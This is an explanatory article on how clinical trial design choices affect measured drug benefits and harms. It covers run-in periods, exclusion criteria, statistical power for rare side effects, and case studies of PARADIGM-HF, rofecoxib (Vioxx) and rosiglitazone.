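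Predictive enrichment increases both the relative and the absolute benefit, so the result applies only to patients like those chosen. This isn't a problem if doctors can identify such patients with a blood test. But if the sponsor chose patients by giving everyone the drug and keeping those who improved, doctors can't tell in advance which of their own patients are similar. They can still prescribe exemplin and stop it if the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, but they couldn't do this with a drug meant to prevent strokes.

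A sponsor can also choose patients who are likely to do badly on the comparator. Suppose exemplin's maker recruits only people whose blood pressure stayed high on the standard pill, and randomises them to exemplin or more of the standard pill. Exemplin could do much better in this trial without being the better drug for most people. The FDA considers such trials useful because doctors need to know what to try when the first drug fails, but the trials don't show which drug to try first.

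### What happens in a run-in

In a *placebo run-in*, every eligible patient takes placebo, usually for a few weeks and often without knowing it. The researchers then drop those who improved a lot or missed too many tablets, and randomise the rest. In ASCEND, a trial of aspirin and fish oil in people with diabetes, more than 40% of those who entered the run-in were not randomised, mostly because they did not want to continue or did not return questionnaires. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* argues that randomising these people would have caused a "catastrophic loss of statistical power".

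If researchers want to exclude patients who don't take their tablets reliably, they have to do so before randomisation. The FDA does not accept dropping them from the analysis afterwards, because they may differ in other ways from patients who do. Taking tablets reliably has been linked to patients' outcomes even when the tablets were placebo.

In an *active run-in*, everyone takes the new drug first. Researchers drop patients who cannot tolerate it, and sometimes those who do not respond, then randomise the rest to the drug or the control treatment. Dropping these patients can greatly change the side effects a trial records. Suppose 1,000 people start exemplin, and 200 of them (20%) get side effects so bad that they have to stop within two weeks. Of the other 800, 40 get such side effects later.

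- With the run-in, the trial records side effects in 40 of 800 patients on exemplin, or 5%.
- Without it, the trial would record them in 240 of 1,000, or 24%.

The run-in also makes the benefit look bigger. If exemplin lowers blood pressure by 5 points in people who keep taking it and does nothing for those who stop, the average benefit among everyone who starts is 4 points. Detecting a 4-point benefit would take nearly 300 patients per arm, instead of the 190 needed to detect 5 points.

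In two large trials of carvedilol for heart failure, some patients who could not tolerate the drug died during the run-in. The FDA considers the benefits found in those trials valid for the patients studied, but says the drug looked better tolerated than it would be in people starting treatment. If everyone takes the drug during the run-in, nobody can tell which deaths it caused. When researchers tested moricizine, the third drug from the CAST trial of heart rhythm drugs, they randomised the run-in, and nearly all the deaths in that phase were among patients taking it.

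Randomised withdrawal trials, in which some patients switch from the drug to placebo, are also a form of enrichment, because they generally include only people who already seem to benefit. One such trial, of a drug for cataplexy (sudden attacks of muscle weakness), needed only 55 long-term users and two weeks. The median number of attacks rose by 21 in the placebo group and did not change among those who stayed on the drug. Doctors can learn from such a result whether people who do well on the drug should continue, but not how many new patients will do well. If stopping the drug suddenly causes symptoms of its own, the trial will also exaggerate the drug's benefit.

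Unlike the secret choice of site in Di Tillio and colleagues' model, a run-in is written into the protocol, so a regulator can allow for it. Readers of the published report often can't, because the number of people excluded may be missing. Only 38 of the 66 cardiovascular trials in *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* reported how many people they had excluded during the run-in. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials*, a review of 34 trials, found that a median of 28% of participants left at this stage, compared with 16% in an earlier review. The 66 cardiovascular trials found about the same effects on non-fatal heart attacks and strokes as matched trials without a run-in, but 42 of them had used only placebo in the run-in, so this provides little reassurance about active run-ins.

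### Placebo run-ins in antidepressant trials

Many people with depression improve on placebo, which makes it harder to show that a drug works. Some trials therefore begin with a placebo run-in, in which everyone takes placebo and those who improve are removed. This should widen the gap between drug and placebo. Scott, Sharpe and colleagues tested this in *Association of single-blind placebo run-in periods with the placebo response*, using 347 trials, half of which had a run-in. They could compare outcomes in 189 of them. The table gives the average improvement, in standard deviations.

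| | With placebo run-in | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement on placebo | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Improvement on the drug | 1.42 | 1.55 |
| Difference between drug and placebo | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Patients improved less on placebo after a placebo run-in, as intended, but they also improved less on the drug, so the measured benefit was the same. This may be because people who improve early on placebo would also have done well on the drug. Scott and colleagues recommend ending run-ins in antidepressant trials because they cost money, probably require deceiving patients and make the results harder to apply to other patients.

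Not all the evidence agrees. *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* cites a review in which antidepressants for children looked 15% more effective in trials with a run-in. All these comparisons are between different trials, which may differ in other ways. But if Scott and colleagues are right, companies have been paying for run-ins that do not help them, which suggests they use them more out of habit than as a strategy.

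### PARADIGM-HF

PARADIGM-HF, a large heart failure trial that Novartis funded and helped design, had two active run-ins. Novartis wanted to show that its new drug, sacubitril/valsartan, was better than enalapril. Patients could enter only if they had already been taking at least a modest dose of enalapril or a similar drug. They then took enalapril at the trial's full dose for about two weeks, followed by sacubitril/valsartan for about four. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reported how many patients dropped out during these run-ins.

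| | Enalapril run-in | Sacubitril/valsartan run-in |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 10,513 | 9,419 |
| Left because of side effects | 591 (5.6%) | 547 (5.8%) |
| Died | 49 (0.5%) | 47 (0.5%) |
| Left for other reasons | 462 (4.4%) | 383 (4.1%) |

The researchers randomised the remaining 8,442 patients, about 80% of those who had started. Over a median of 27 months, 21.8% of patients on the new drug died of cardiovascular causes or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 26.5% on enalapril, a relative reduction in risk of about 20%. Deaths from any cause were also lower on the new drug, at 17.0% compared with 19.8%.

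Milton Packer, one of the two leaders of PARADIGM-HF, defended the run-ins in *Perspectives on PARADIGM-HF* (2014), an online debate hosted by NEJM, which had published the trial. He argued that a run-in closely resembles ordinary practice, because doctors do not keep patients on a drug they cannot tolerate. He added that the FDA had strongly supported the design. John McMurray, the other leader, said regulators needed to be sure that the enalapril patients were getting a dose known to save lives.

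Vinay Prasad, who had not yet joined the FDA, replied that a doctor wants to know which drug to start. To answer that, researchers would randomise patients to start one drug or the other, let them switch if they had trouble, and compare the two groups. PARADIGM-HF instead tested whether people who had tolerated both drugs should stay on the new one or go back to the old one. Prasad also objected that the run-in was twice as long for the new drug, and that doctors could not tell in advance who would drop out.

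Prasad was right that these are different questions, but the answers may be similar. Desai, Solomon and colleagues (2016), in *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization*, estimated what the trial would have found without the run-ins. According to ReachMD's *Literature*, a digest for doctors, the patients who left during the run-ins tended to have lower blood pressure, weaker kidneys and more severe heart failure, so the researchers first gave extra weight to randomised patients who resembled them. The reduction in risk was still 20%. They then assumed that the patients who left would have done equally well on either drug, and the reduction fell to 16%.

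Neither calculation accounts for possible harm from the new drug to the people who left. But if it had raised their risk by 20%, and they were a fifth of all patients and otherwise had the same risk as the rest, the overall reduction would still have been about 12%. The team included both of the trial's leaders, but this rough check does not depend on their methods. The American College of Cardiology's *PARADIGM-HF* (2015) adds that the researchers stopped the trial early because the drug was doing so well, which also tends to exaggerate benefits.

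The run-ins probably distorted the side-effect results more. After randomisation, 10.7% of patients on sacubitril/valsartan stopped taking it because of side effects, compared with 12.3% on enalapril. Adding those who left during its run-in raises the figure for sacubitril/valsartan to about 15%. Even that figure covers only people who had just tolerated a full dose of enalapril, which has some of the same side effects. McMurray and colleagues pointed out that patients left the enalapril run-in at a faster rate, but this comparison is unfair to enalapril because only patients who had tolerated it went on to the sacubitril/valsartan run-in. According to the US label for sacubitril/valsartan, reproduced by Medthority, side-effect rates in the main trial were "lower than expected in practice" because of the run-in.

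How much lower depends on the patient. *Safety and Tolerability of Initiating Maximum-Dose Sacubitril-Valsartan* followed clinic patients who were already taking full doses of older drugs. Within a year, 12% stopped taking sacubitril-valsartan because of side effects, a similar share to that in the trial. The American College of Cardiology's *Tolerability of Sacubitril/Valsartan in Advanced Heart Failure* (2022) describes a trial in much sicker patients. About one in six could not tolerate three to seven days on even a quarter of the full dose.

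It is hard to call these run-ins a trick, because McMurray and colleagues published the losses in full and the label warns doctors about them. A US government agency, which had no drug to sell, had also used an active run-in in CAST.

### Who never gets in

Exclusion criteria keep people out before any run-in begins. *Characteristics and Treatments of Patients Enrolled in the CHAMP‐HF Registry* cites a study of 210 heart failure patients at the Cleveland Clinic, in which 71% fitted the approved use of sacubitril/valsartan but only 26% met PARADIGM-HF's entry criteria. *"Real World" Eligibility for Sacubitril/Valsartan in Unselected Heart Failure Patients* found that between 34% and 76% of patients in Sweden qualified, depending on the dose of the older drugs they had to be taking already.

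A trial's results can hold for ordinary patients even if it would have excluded most of them. Ordinary American outpatients in the CHAMP-HF registry closely resembled the people in PARADIGM-HF. Their predicted risk of dying within a year was about 12%, compared with 10% in the trial.

In 2007, Harriette Van Spall and colleagues looked more broadly at exclusions in 283 trials from leading medical journals. They judged fewer than half of the exclusion criteria to be strongly justified. Industry-funded trials were more likely than others to exclude people because of their age, other illnesses or other medicines. This may be partly because companies mostly test drugs, and drug trials had more exclusions than other trials.

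A trial can miss a drug's harms if it excludes the patients most at risk of them. A 1999 trial found that spironolactone saved lives in severe heart failure and seldom raised potassium to dangerous levels, but it had excluded people with high potassium or poor kidney function. David Juurlink and colleagues later found that hospital admissions for high potassium rose among older heart failure patients in Ontario who were taking drugs like enalapril, from 2.4 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 11.0 in 2001, as doctors prescribed far more spironolactone. Some of those doctors probably also checked potassium less often than the trial's staff had, so the exclusions may not explain the whole increase.

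Companies might not lose much by admitting more people. The FDA doubts that unrelated illnesses and medicines interfere with measuring a drug's effect. In 2021 Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University and the drug company Genentech tested this idea with the records of about 61,000 people with advanced lung cancer. They imitated ten completed trials by comparing patients whose doctors had given them the drugs, first applying each trial's original criteria and then dropping those that made little difference. The number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the estimated survival benefit grew slightly. Estimates from such records can be wrong because doctors do not choose treatments at random. The records also contain less information about side effects, a common reason for excluding frail patients.

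### When a narrower trial is more informative

Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, shows what enrichment can achieve. It attaches to a protein called HER2, which about a quarter of breast cancers produce in excess. The trials in advanced cancer enrolled only patients with these tumours, and the drug extended their median survival by about five months. FDA estimates that a trial in all patients would have found a gain of less than two months. Trastuzumab can also damage the heart, so FDA might have found it hard to approve the drug on that result. If FDA had approved it for all patients, about three-quarters of those taking it would have risked heart damage without benefiting.

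A trial in all patients would also have needed many more people. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, its average effect across all of them is a quarter as big. Detecting that smaller effect takes 16 times as many patients, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

However, a trial of likely responders provides no evidence about anyone else. A combination of two older heart failure drugs, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine, had shown no overall benefit in earlier trials, but it seemed to help black patients. A trial of 1,050 people who identified as black confirmed this, and the FDA approved the combination for them alone. The earlier trials had also suggested that white patients might benefit about a third as much, but confirming this would have taken about 16,000 people.

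The FDA encourages companies to include some patients who are less likely to respond, unless earlier studies or the way the drug works make it clear that they won't. Trials will usually include too few of these patients to settle whether the drug helps them, but will give doctors an estimate. The estimate matters most when these patients have few other treatments and doctors are likely to try the drug on them anyway.

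## How large must a trial be to detect a rare harm?

Excluding frail patients makes side effects rarer in a trial, but a trial that admits everyone can still miss a rare harm if it is too small. A trial with 190 patients per arm can show that exemplin, the invented blood pressure pill, beats placebo. Finding out whether the pill causes one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients might take a trial more than 100 times as large.

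### When nobody in the trial is harmed

Suppose n patients take exemplin and none of them gets liver failure. If each patient's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the risk at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 300 patients take exemplin without a single case, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100.

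Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States have agreed on how many patients should take a new drug before approval if it is intended for long-term use against a disease that is not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline known as ICH E1, gives the numbers. The second column applies the rule of three to them.

| Patients who should take the drug | Highest plausible risk if none is harmed |
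|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 for six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 for a year | 3 in 100 |

The guideline does not expect companies to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If exemplin caused liver failure in 1 in 1,000 patients, a group of 1,500 taking it would have a 78% chance of including at least one case, but one case would rarely prove that the drug caused it. If a million people then took exemplin, about 1,000 would get liver failure.

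Companies may need more patients if animal studies, similar drugs or the way the drug works suggest a particular danger. They may also need more if the benefit is small or rests on a surrogate endpoint. If the drug might cause more cases of an already common illness, the guideline says trials may need enough patients to detect an increase of a stated size.

### When the harm also has other causes

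Some patients will have heart attacks whether or not they take exemplin, so the company has to compare two rates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 patients has a heart attack on placebo (p₁) and 2 in 1,000 on exemplin (p₂). For 80% power at the usual significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 heart attacks per 1,000 patients would take about 23,500 patients per group, with about 24 heart attacks expected on placebo and 47 on exemplin. At the $41,000 per participant that Adusumilli and Vemulapati use, the trial would cost $1.9 billion. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100 would take about 2,300 patients per group, and a doubling from 1 to 2 per 10,000 would take about 235,000.

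With 1,500 patients per group, the trial would have roughly a 2% chance of finding a statistically significant excess of heart attacks. Suppose it recorded two heart attacks on placebo and three on exemplin. The company could truthfully report "no significant difference", but the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk would run from 0.17 to 18, so exemplin might prevent most heart attacks or cause many more. Singh and Loke (2012) warn against treating such a result as proof of safety in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*.

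When cases are this rare, one patient can change the conclusion. Singh and Loke describe a trial of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, in which 14 patients on the drug and 6 on placebo had bladder tumours (p ≈ 0.07). The investigators thought 11 of the tumours had appeared too soon for the drug to have caused them, and excluding those leaves 6 on the drug and 3 on placebo. Excluding only one benign tumour from the placebo group instead leaves 14 and 5, a statistically significant difference.

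Tsang, Colley and Lynd (2009), in *Inadequate statistical power to detect clinically significant differences in adverse event rates*, calculated the power of published trials that had reported no significant difference in serious harms. According to Stegenga (2016), in *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, it ranged from 7% to 37%, so even the trial with the most power was more likely to miss a real difference than to detect it.

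A later review covered 12 trials of five common drugs, including the antidepressant sertraline. Power was below 80% for 122 of the 150 side effects assessed (81%). Even among side effects that might affect at least 1 patient in 10, the trials had enough power for only 10 of 19. But the reviewers calculated each trial's power to detect the difference it had actually observed. If a drug does not cause headaches, that difference will usually be small, and the calculated power will be low however large the trial is. The 81% figure therefore probably overstates the problem.

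### What Merck designed its rofecoxib trials to show

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a drug whose harm took years to establish. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding, and Merck hoped rofecoxib would relieve pain more safely. The FDA approved it in 1999.

By then Merck had some reason to worry about blood clots. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) reports that a study Merck sponsored in 1996–97 found that rofecoxib roughly halved the traces in urine of prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clotting. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, who wrote the paper, were not neutral, as they had access to Merck's internal documents because they had worked for patients suing the company.

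The company's large trial, VIGOR, compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main objective was to compare the risk of confirmed ulcers, perforations and bleeds, according to the FDA's review, *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that rofecoxib roughly halved serious problems of this kind.

The design suited that question. Naproxen was a widely used drug with a known stomach risk, and leaving people with painful arthritis on placebo for months would have been hard to justify. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* notes that Merck also excluded people with severe, active heart disease and did not allow low-dose aspirin. Aspirin can cause ulcers, so allowing it would have made the two drugs harder to compare.

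The same choices made VIGOR a poor test of heart safety. More patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, and the VIGOR paper suggested that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does. Without a placebo group, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

A second large trial, ADVANTAGE, also compared rofecoxib with naproxen, in 5,586 people with osteoarthritis. It lasted only three months. Fewer patients stopped taking rofecoxib than naproxen (5.9% against 8.1%). *Seeding Trials* (Sox and Rennie, 2008) calls it a *seeding trial*, one that a company runs mainly to get doctors into the habit of prescribing its drug. Sox edited the journal that had published ADVANTAGE, and learned of the trial's purpose only when a consultant to the patients' lawyers wrote to him.

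Kevin Hill and colleagues, some of whom had also worked for those lawyers, then published an analysis of Merck's internal documents. They found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that the company tracked how much rofecoxib the participating doctors prescribed, according to NEJM Clinician. *Bad seed* reports that each doctor was to recruit only about six patients, and that a Merck research chief called the study "intellectually redundant". Merck replied that ADVANTAGE was a double-blind trial with a legitimate scientific purpose, designed to answer new questions about the drug's use in primary care, according to the Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*.

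Both descriptions could be true, since a marketing department can commission a properly blinded trial. Sox and Rennie themselves doubt that a trial should be judged by its sponsor's intent. They argue that a trial of an important, unsettled question is worth joining even if the sponsor wants to sell more of the drug. In their view, the doctors in ADVANTAGE should have asked whether earlier trials had already answered its question.

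### What Merck left out of its reports

The VIGOR article, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, omitted three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. Three of the journal's editors gave the figures with and without those heart attacks in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
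|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted to the journal | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| With the three missing cases added | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| As submitted, patients who did not need aspirin | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| With the three missing cases added, patients who did not need aspirin | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Merck said the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. But a July 2000 memo showed that at least two of the authors had known about them for more than four months before publication, so there was time to add them. Curfman and colleagues also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before Merck's team first submitted it.

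The three omitted heart attacks made little difference to the overall relative risk, which was already above 4 without them. How the article presented the data probably mattered more. It gave percentages instead of counts, and described the difference as a lower risk on naproxen. It also suggested that the excess was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin to protect their hearts. In that group, eight people had heart attacks on rofecoxib and none did on naproxen. But even without the three omitted cases, the confidence interval for the relative risk among everyone else reached 10, so the data never showed that rofecoxib was safe for them.

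Berman (2021) argues that a careful editor should have noticed VIGOR's defects and that the FDA's advisers avoided the question of heart risk when they met in February 2001.

Missing cases may have mattered more in ADVANTAGE. According to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, the published article reported five heart attacks on rofecoxib and one on naproxen, but did not mention three other cardiac deaths. The reported difference was not statistically significant. If all three patients had taken rofecoxib and their deaths had been counted as heart attacks, the totals would have been eight and one, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Merck's lawyer said the company had given the FDA all its data and that its scientists had legitimately disagreed about the cause of one death. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the article's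 first author said that Merck had designed and run the trial and written the first draft, and that he "went with the cardiovascular data" he was given.

Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, had written in an email that the heart problems "are clearly there". A company representative later called this a first reaction to the VIGOR results and said Merck had then found no extra cardiovascular risk in two placebo-controlled trials in people with Alzheimer's disease (California Healthline, *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*). But a drug safety researcher told KFF Health News that patients in those trials were about twice as likely to die on rofecoxib as on placebo (*2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx*). Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who reviewed how Merck had presented these deaths, warned that selective reporting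 can misrepresent a drug's risks and benefits (Medical Xpress, 2008).

### How much was chance

VIGOR's fivefold difference in heart attacks was probably an overestimate. About 1 in 1,000 patients on naproxen had a heart attack, so if rofecoxib had doubled that risk, a trial of VIGOR's size would have had only about a 13% chance of a significant result. A trial with so little power usually reaches significance only if chance exaggerates the effect. Counting strokes and other clots as well as heart attacks gave a relative risk of about 2.4 in VIGOR.

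Combining all of Merck's arthritis trials gave a similar figure. By the end of 2000, almost four years before Merck withdrew the drug, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, with a relative risk of 2.3 (1.22 to 4.33).

Merck's explanation, that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, had some support. In the trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo, the relative risk of heart attack was 1.04, as one would expect if rofecoxib were harmless. But those trials had so few heart attacks that the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12. And for naproxen alone to account for the difference in VIGOR, where there were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, it would have had to prevent 80% of the heart attacks its users would otherwise have had. Observational studies suggested that it prevented about 14%.

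The APPROVe trial settled the matter, although Merck had designed it to test whether rofecoxib prevents colon polyps. It gave about 2,600 people rofecoxib or placebo for three years and excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease, according to Karha and Topol. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11), according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* puts the difference at about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients treated for up to three years. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

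APPROVe had a third as many patients as VIGOR but followed them for longer, so it covered more patient-years (about 6,400 compared with 5,400). It counted strokes and other clots as well as heart attacks, which gave it roughly 80% power to detect a doubling of risk. Because its control group took a placebo, it also ruled out the naproxen explanation.

### Finding harms after approval

Regulators rely heavily on reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug on sale has caused harm. About two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 drew on such reports, according to Singh and Loke. The reports work best for unusual illnesses. Doctors who had prescribed the epilepsy drug felbamate reported aplastic anaemia, a rare failure of the bone marrow, at several times the normal rate, and regulators acted. But when an elderly arthritis patient has a heart attack, the doctor has little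 reason to blame a painkiller. Stegenga cites an estimate that reporting systems miss 94% of side effects.

Since 2007 US law has also let FDA require companies to run safety studies after approval, but many post-approval studies finish late. In 2017 Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues looked at studies that FDA had required, or companies had promised, for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years after approval, companies had completed only about half and had not started about a fifth. Some of these studies were about dosing or other matters besides safety. FDA's annual reports show better progress, partly because they count a study that has not begun as on schedule until it misses a deadline.

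### Do companies keep safety studies small on purpose?

Some Merck documents suggest that its staff thought about how to keep a heart risk from showing. In 1997 one official wrote that unless patients on rofecoxib also took aspirin, a study would show more blood clots, which would "kill the drug". But aspirin would have weakened the evidence that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach. A colleague, Alise Reicin, instead proposed excluding people at high risk of heart problems, according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, a digest of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

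In 2002 Merck also cancelled a heart safety trial in 20,000 people just before it was due to start. The trial would have produced data by March 2004, six months before Vioxx was withdrawn, according to California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck's Knowledge of Vioxx Risk*. The cancellation is consistent with Merck not wanting to know whether the drug was harmful, but there were also good ethical reasons for it. The participants would already have had acute coronary syndrome, a dangerous heart condition, and the drug was suspected of causing heart attacks.

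These documents concern which patients to study and whether to run a trial at all, and they do not show that Merck deliberately made its trials too small. VIGOR was large because ulcers and bleeds are uncommon, and its size also helped expose the heart attacks. Its patients had rheumatoid arthritis, and people with that disease have a higher risk of heart disease than most, so Merck had not chosen the patients least likely to reveal the problem.

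Cost and ethics can explain why companies run small trials, even if they have no wish to hide harm. Few companies could pay $1.9 billion to look for one possible side effect, and a trial of that size would expose 23,500 people to a drug that might not work. *An empirical comparison of the harmful effects for randomized controlled trials* (2023) notes that researchers usually choose a trial's size to measure efficacy, whoever funds it. The power calculations by Tsang and colleagues therefore do not show that companies' trials are worse at detecting harm than anyone else's.

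Regulators also set the minimum, and most companies exceed it. Among 84 new drugs for long-term use that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010, the median number of patients tested per drug was 2,338. About a fifth of the drugs fell short of the guideline's recommendations on long-term exposure. The guideline doesn't fully excuse Merck, because it calls for more data when the way a drug works suggests a danger, as the prostacyclin finding arguably did.

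Stegenga argues that companies increase their trials' power to detect benefits at the expense of the power to detect harms. They do this when they exclude the patients most likely to be harmed, but adding patients or extending a trial increases both kinds of power. Companies have little reason to pay for more patients or a longer trial once they can show a benefit, because a drug usually stays on sale unless someone proves that it does harm. Merck could afford to enrol more than 5,000 extra patients in ADVANTAGE, a trial it expected to help sales. A better test of companies' motives is whether they run larger safety trials when regulators require them to rule out a harm, as the FDA began to do for diabetes drugs in 2008 after rosiglitazone came under suspicion.

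## What happened when regulators required heart safety trials of diabetes drugs?

Before 2008, a company could win US approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered blood sugar, without testing whether it caused heart attacks. The FDA then asked every company with a new drug for type 2 diabetes to rule out a large increase in heart risk. This shifted the burden of proof, while the disease and many of the companies stayed the same. If companies make their trials only as informative as suits them, their safety trials should have become much larger after the change.

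### Rosiglitazone

In 1999, SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) the next year, launched rosiglitazone as Avandia. The FDA had approved the drug because it lowered blood sugar. *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that trials of diabetes drugs at the time were typically short and tended to exclude people who already had heart or kidney disease. In 2000, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, the European regulator asked for a long-term study of heart problems in patients taking rosiglitazone, and GSK began a trial called RECORD.

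Before RECORD's results were out, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, found the results of GSK's other trials on a company website. He explains in the interview *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology* that a legal settlement required GSK to post them. New York's attorney general had sued the company for failing to publish negative trials of an antidepressant.

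*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 trials, at least 26 of them unpublished.

| | Rosiglitazone (15,560 patients) | Control (12,283 patients) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

The first odds ratio shows a higher risk of heart attack on rosiglitazone, even though heart attacks were slightly rarer on the drug overall (5.5 per 1,000 patients, compared with 5.9). The overall rates are misleading because the trials divided their patients differently. ADOPT, a long trial in which heart attacks were more common, had twice as many control patients as rosiglitazone patients, while the smaller trials mostly had more patients on rosiglitazone. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared the two groups within each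 trial and then averaged the results.

They acknowledged that the trials were not designed to study heart problems and that in most of them no committee had checked whether reported heart attacks were real. They also acknowledged that there were so few heart attacks that reclassifying a handful could have changed the result.

The results also depended on the choice of statistical method. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, reanalysed the data in several reasonable ways. The increases in heart attacks (p = 0.01) and cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.03) were both significant when they kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups. Neither increase was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.16) when they instead added 12 trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes. Nissen and Wolski had left such trials out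 because an odds ratio is undefined when neither group has any events.

Almost all the estimates still pointed towards harm. In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased heart risk, and the drug got a prominent warning on its label. But by then GSK had tested the drug in more than 15,000 people without establishing whether it caused heart attacks.

### The RECORD trial

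GSK published inconclusive interim results from RECORD in 2007. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the final results. The trial enrolled 4,447 people who were already taking an older type of diabetes pill, either metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together.

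RECORD was a noninferiority trial whose endpoint was cardiovascular death or hospital admission for any cardiovascular reason. The margin was a *hazard ratio* of 1.20, meaning the rate of these events could be at most 20% higher on rosiglitazone than in the control group. After five and a half years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group had reached the endpoint. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16), so rosiglitazone passed.

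This result provides little evidence about heart attacks, because only 64 patients on rosiglitazone and 56 in the control group had one. A 30% increase in heart attacks would have added about 17 cases and raised the total number of patients with an event by about 5%, well within the margin. The hazard ratio for heart attacks alone was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. Even if Nissen and Wolski's figure of 1.43 was right, a trial with 120 heart attacks had only about an even chance of finding a significant increase. The evidence was clearer for heart failure, which hospitalized or killed 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 in the control group.

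RECORD was also *open-label*, so patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. A central committee judged the events without knowing the treatment, but it could judge only what doctors had reported. The FDA's advisers thought the event rate was suspiciously low. Overlooking events equally in both groups would only reduce the trial's statistical power, but if doctors looked harder for events in one group, the hazard ratio would be wrong.

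In September 2010 European regulators ordered rosiglitazone off the market, according to WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010). The FDA kept it on sale, but new patients could get it only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone, the other drug in its class. The agency also halted TIDE, a trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone and standard drugs, and ordered GSK to have independent scientists re-examine the RECORD trial.

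The Duke Clinical Research Institute did this work with funding from GSK. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the institute's staff searched the trial's records for possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes, asked the hospitals for missing documents, and had doctors judge each case again without knowing which treatment the patient had received. The new hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.13, almost the same as before. For cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined, it was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17), compared with 0.93 originally.

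The original committee therefore doesn't seem to have skewed the results. But the Duke team could not recover events that nobody had recorded. Follow-up for the combined outcome was complete for only 83% of patients, and the doctors had enough information to classify fewer than half of the deaths properly.

The FDA removed the main restrictions in November 2013 (FDA, 2013) and the last of them in 2015, explaining that the data had not demonstrated a higher risk of heart attack than with metformin and a sulfonylurea (FDA, 2015). That is accurate, but the data had not ruled out a substantially higher risk either.

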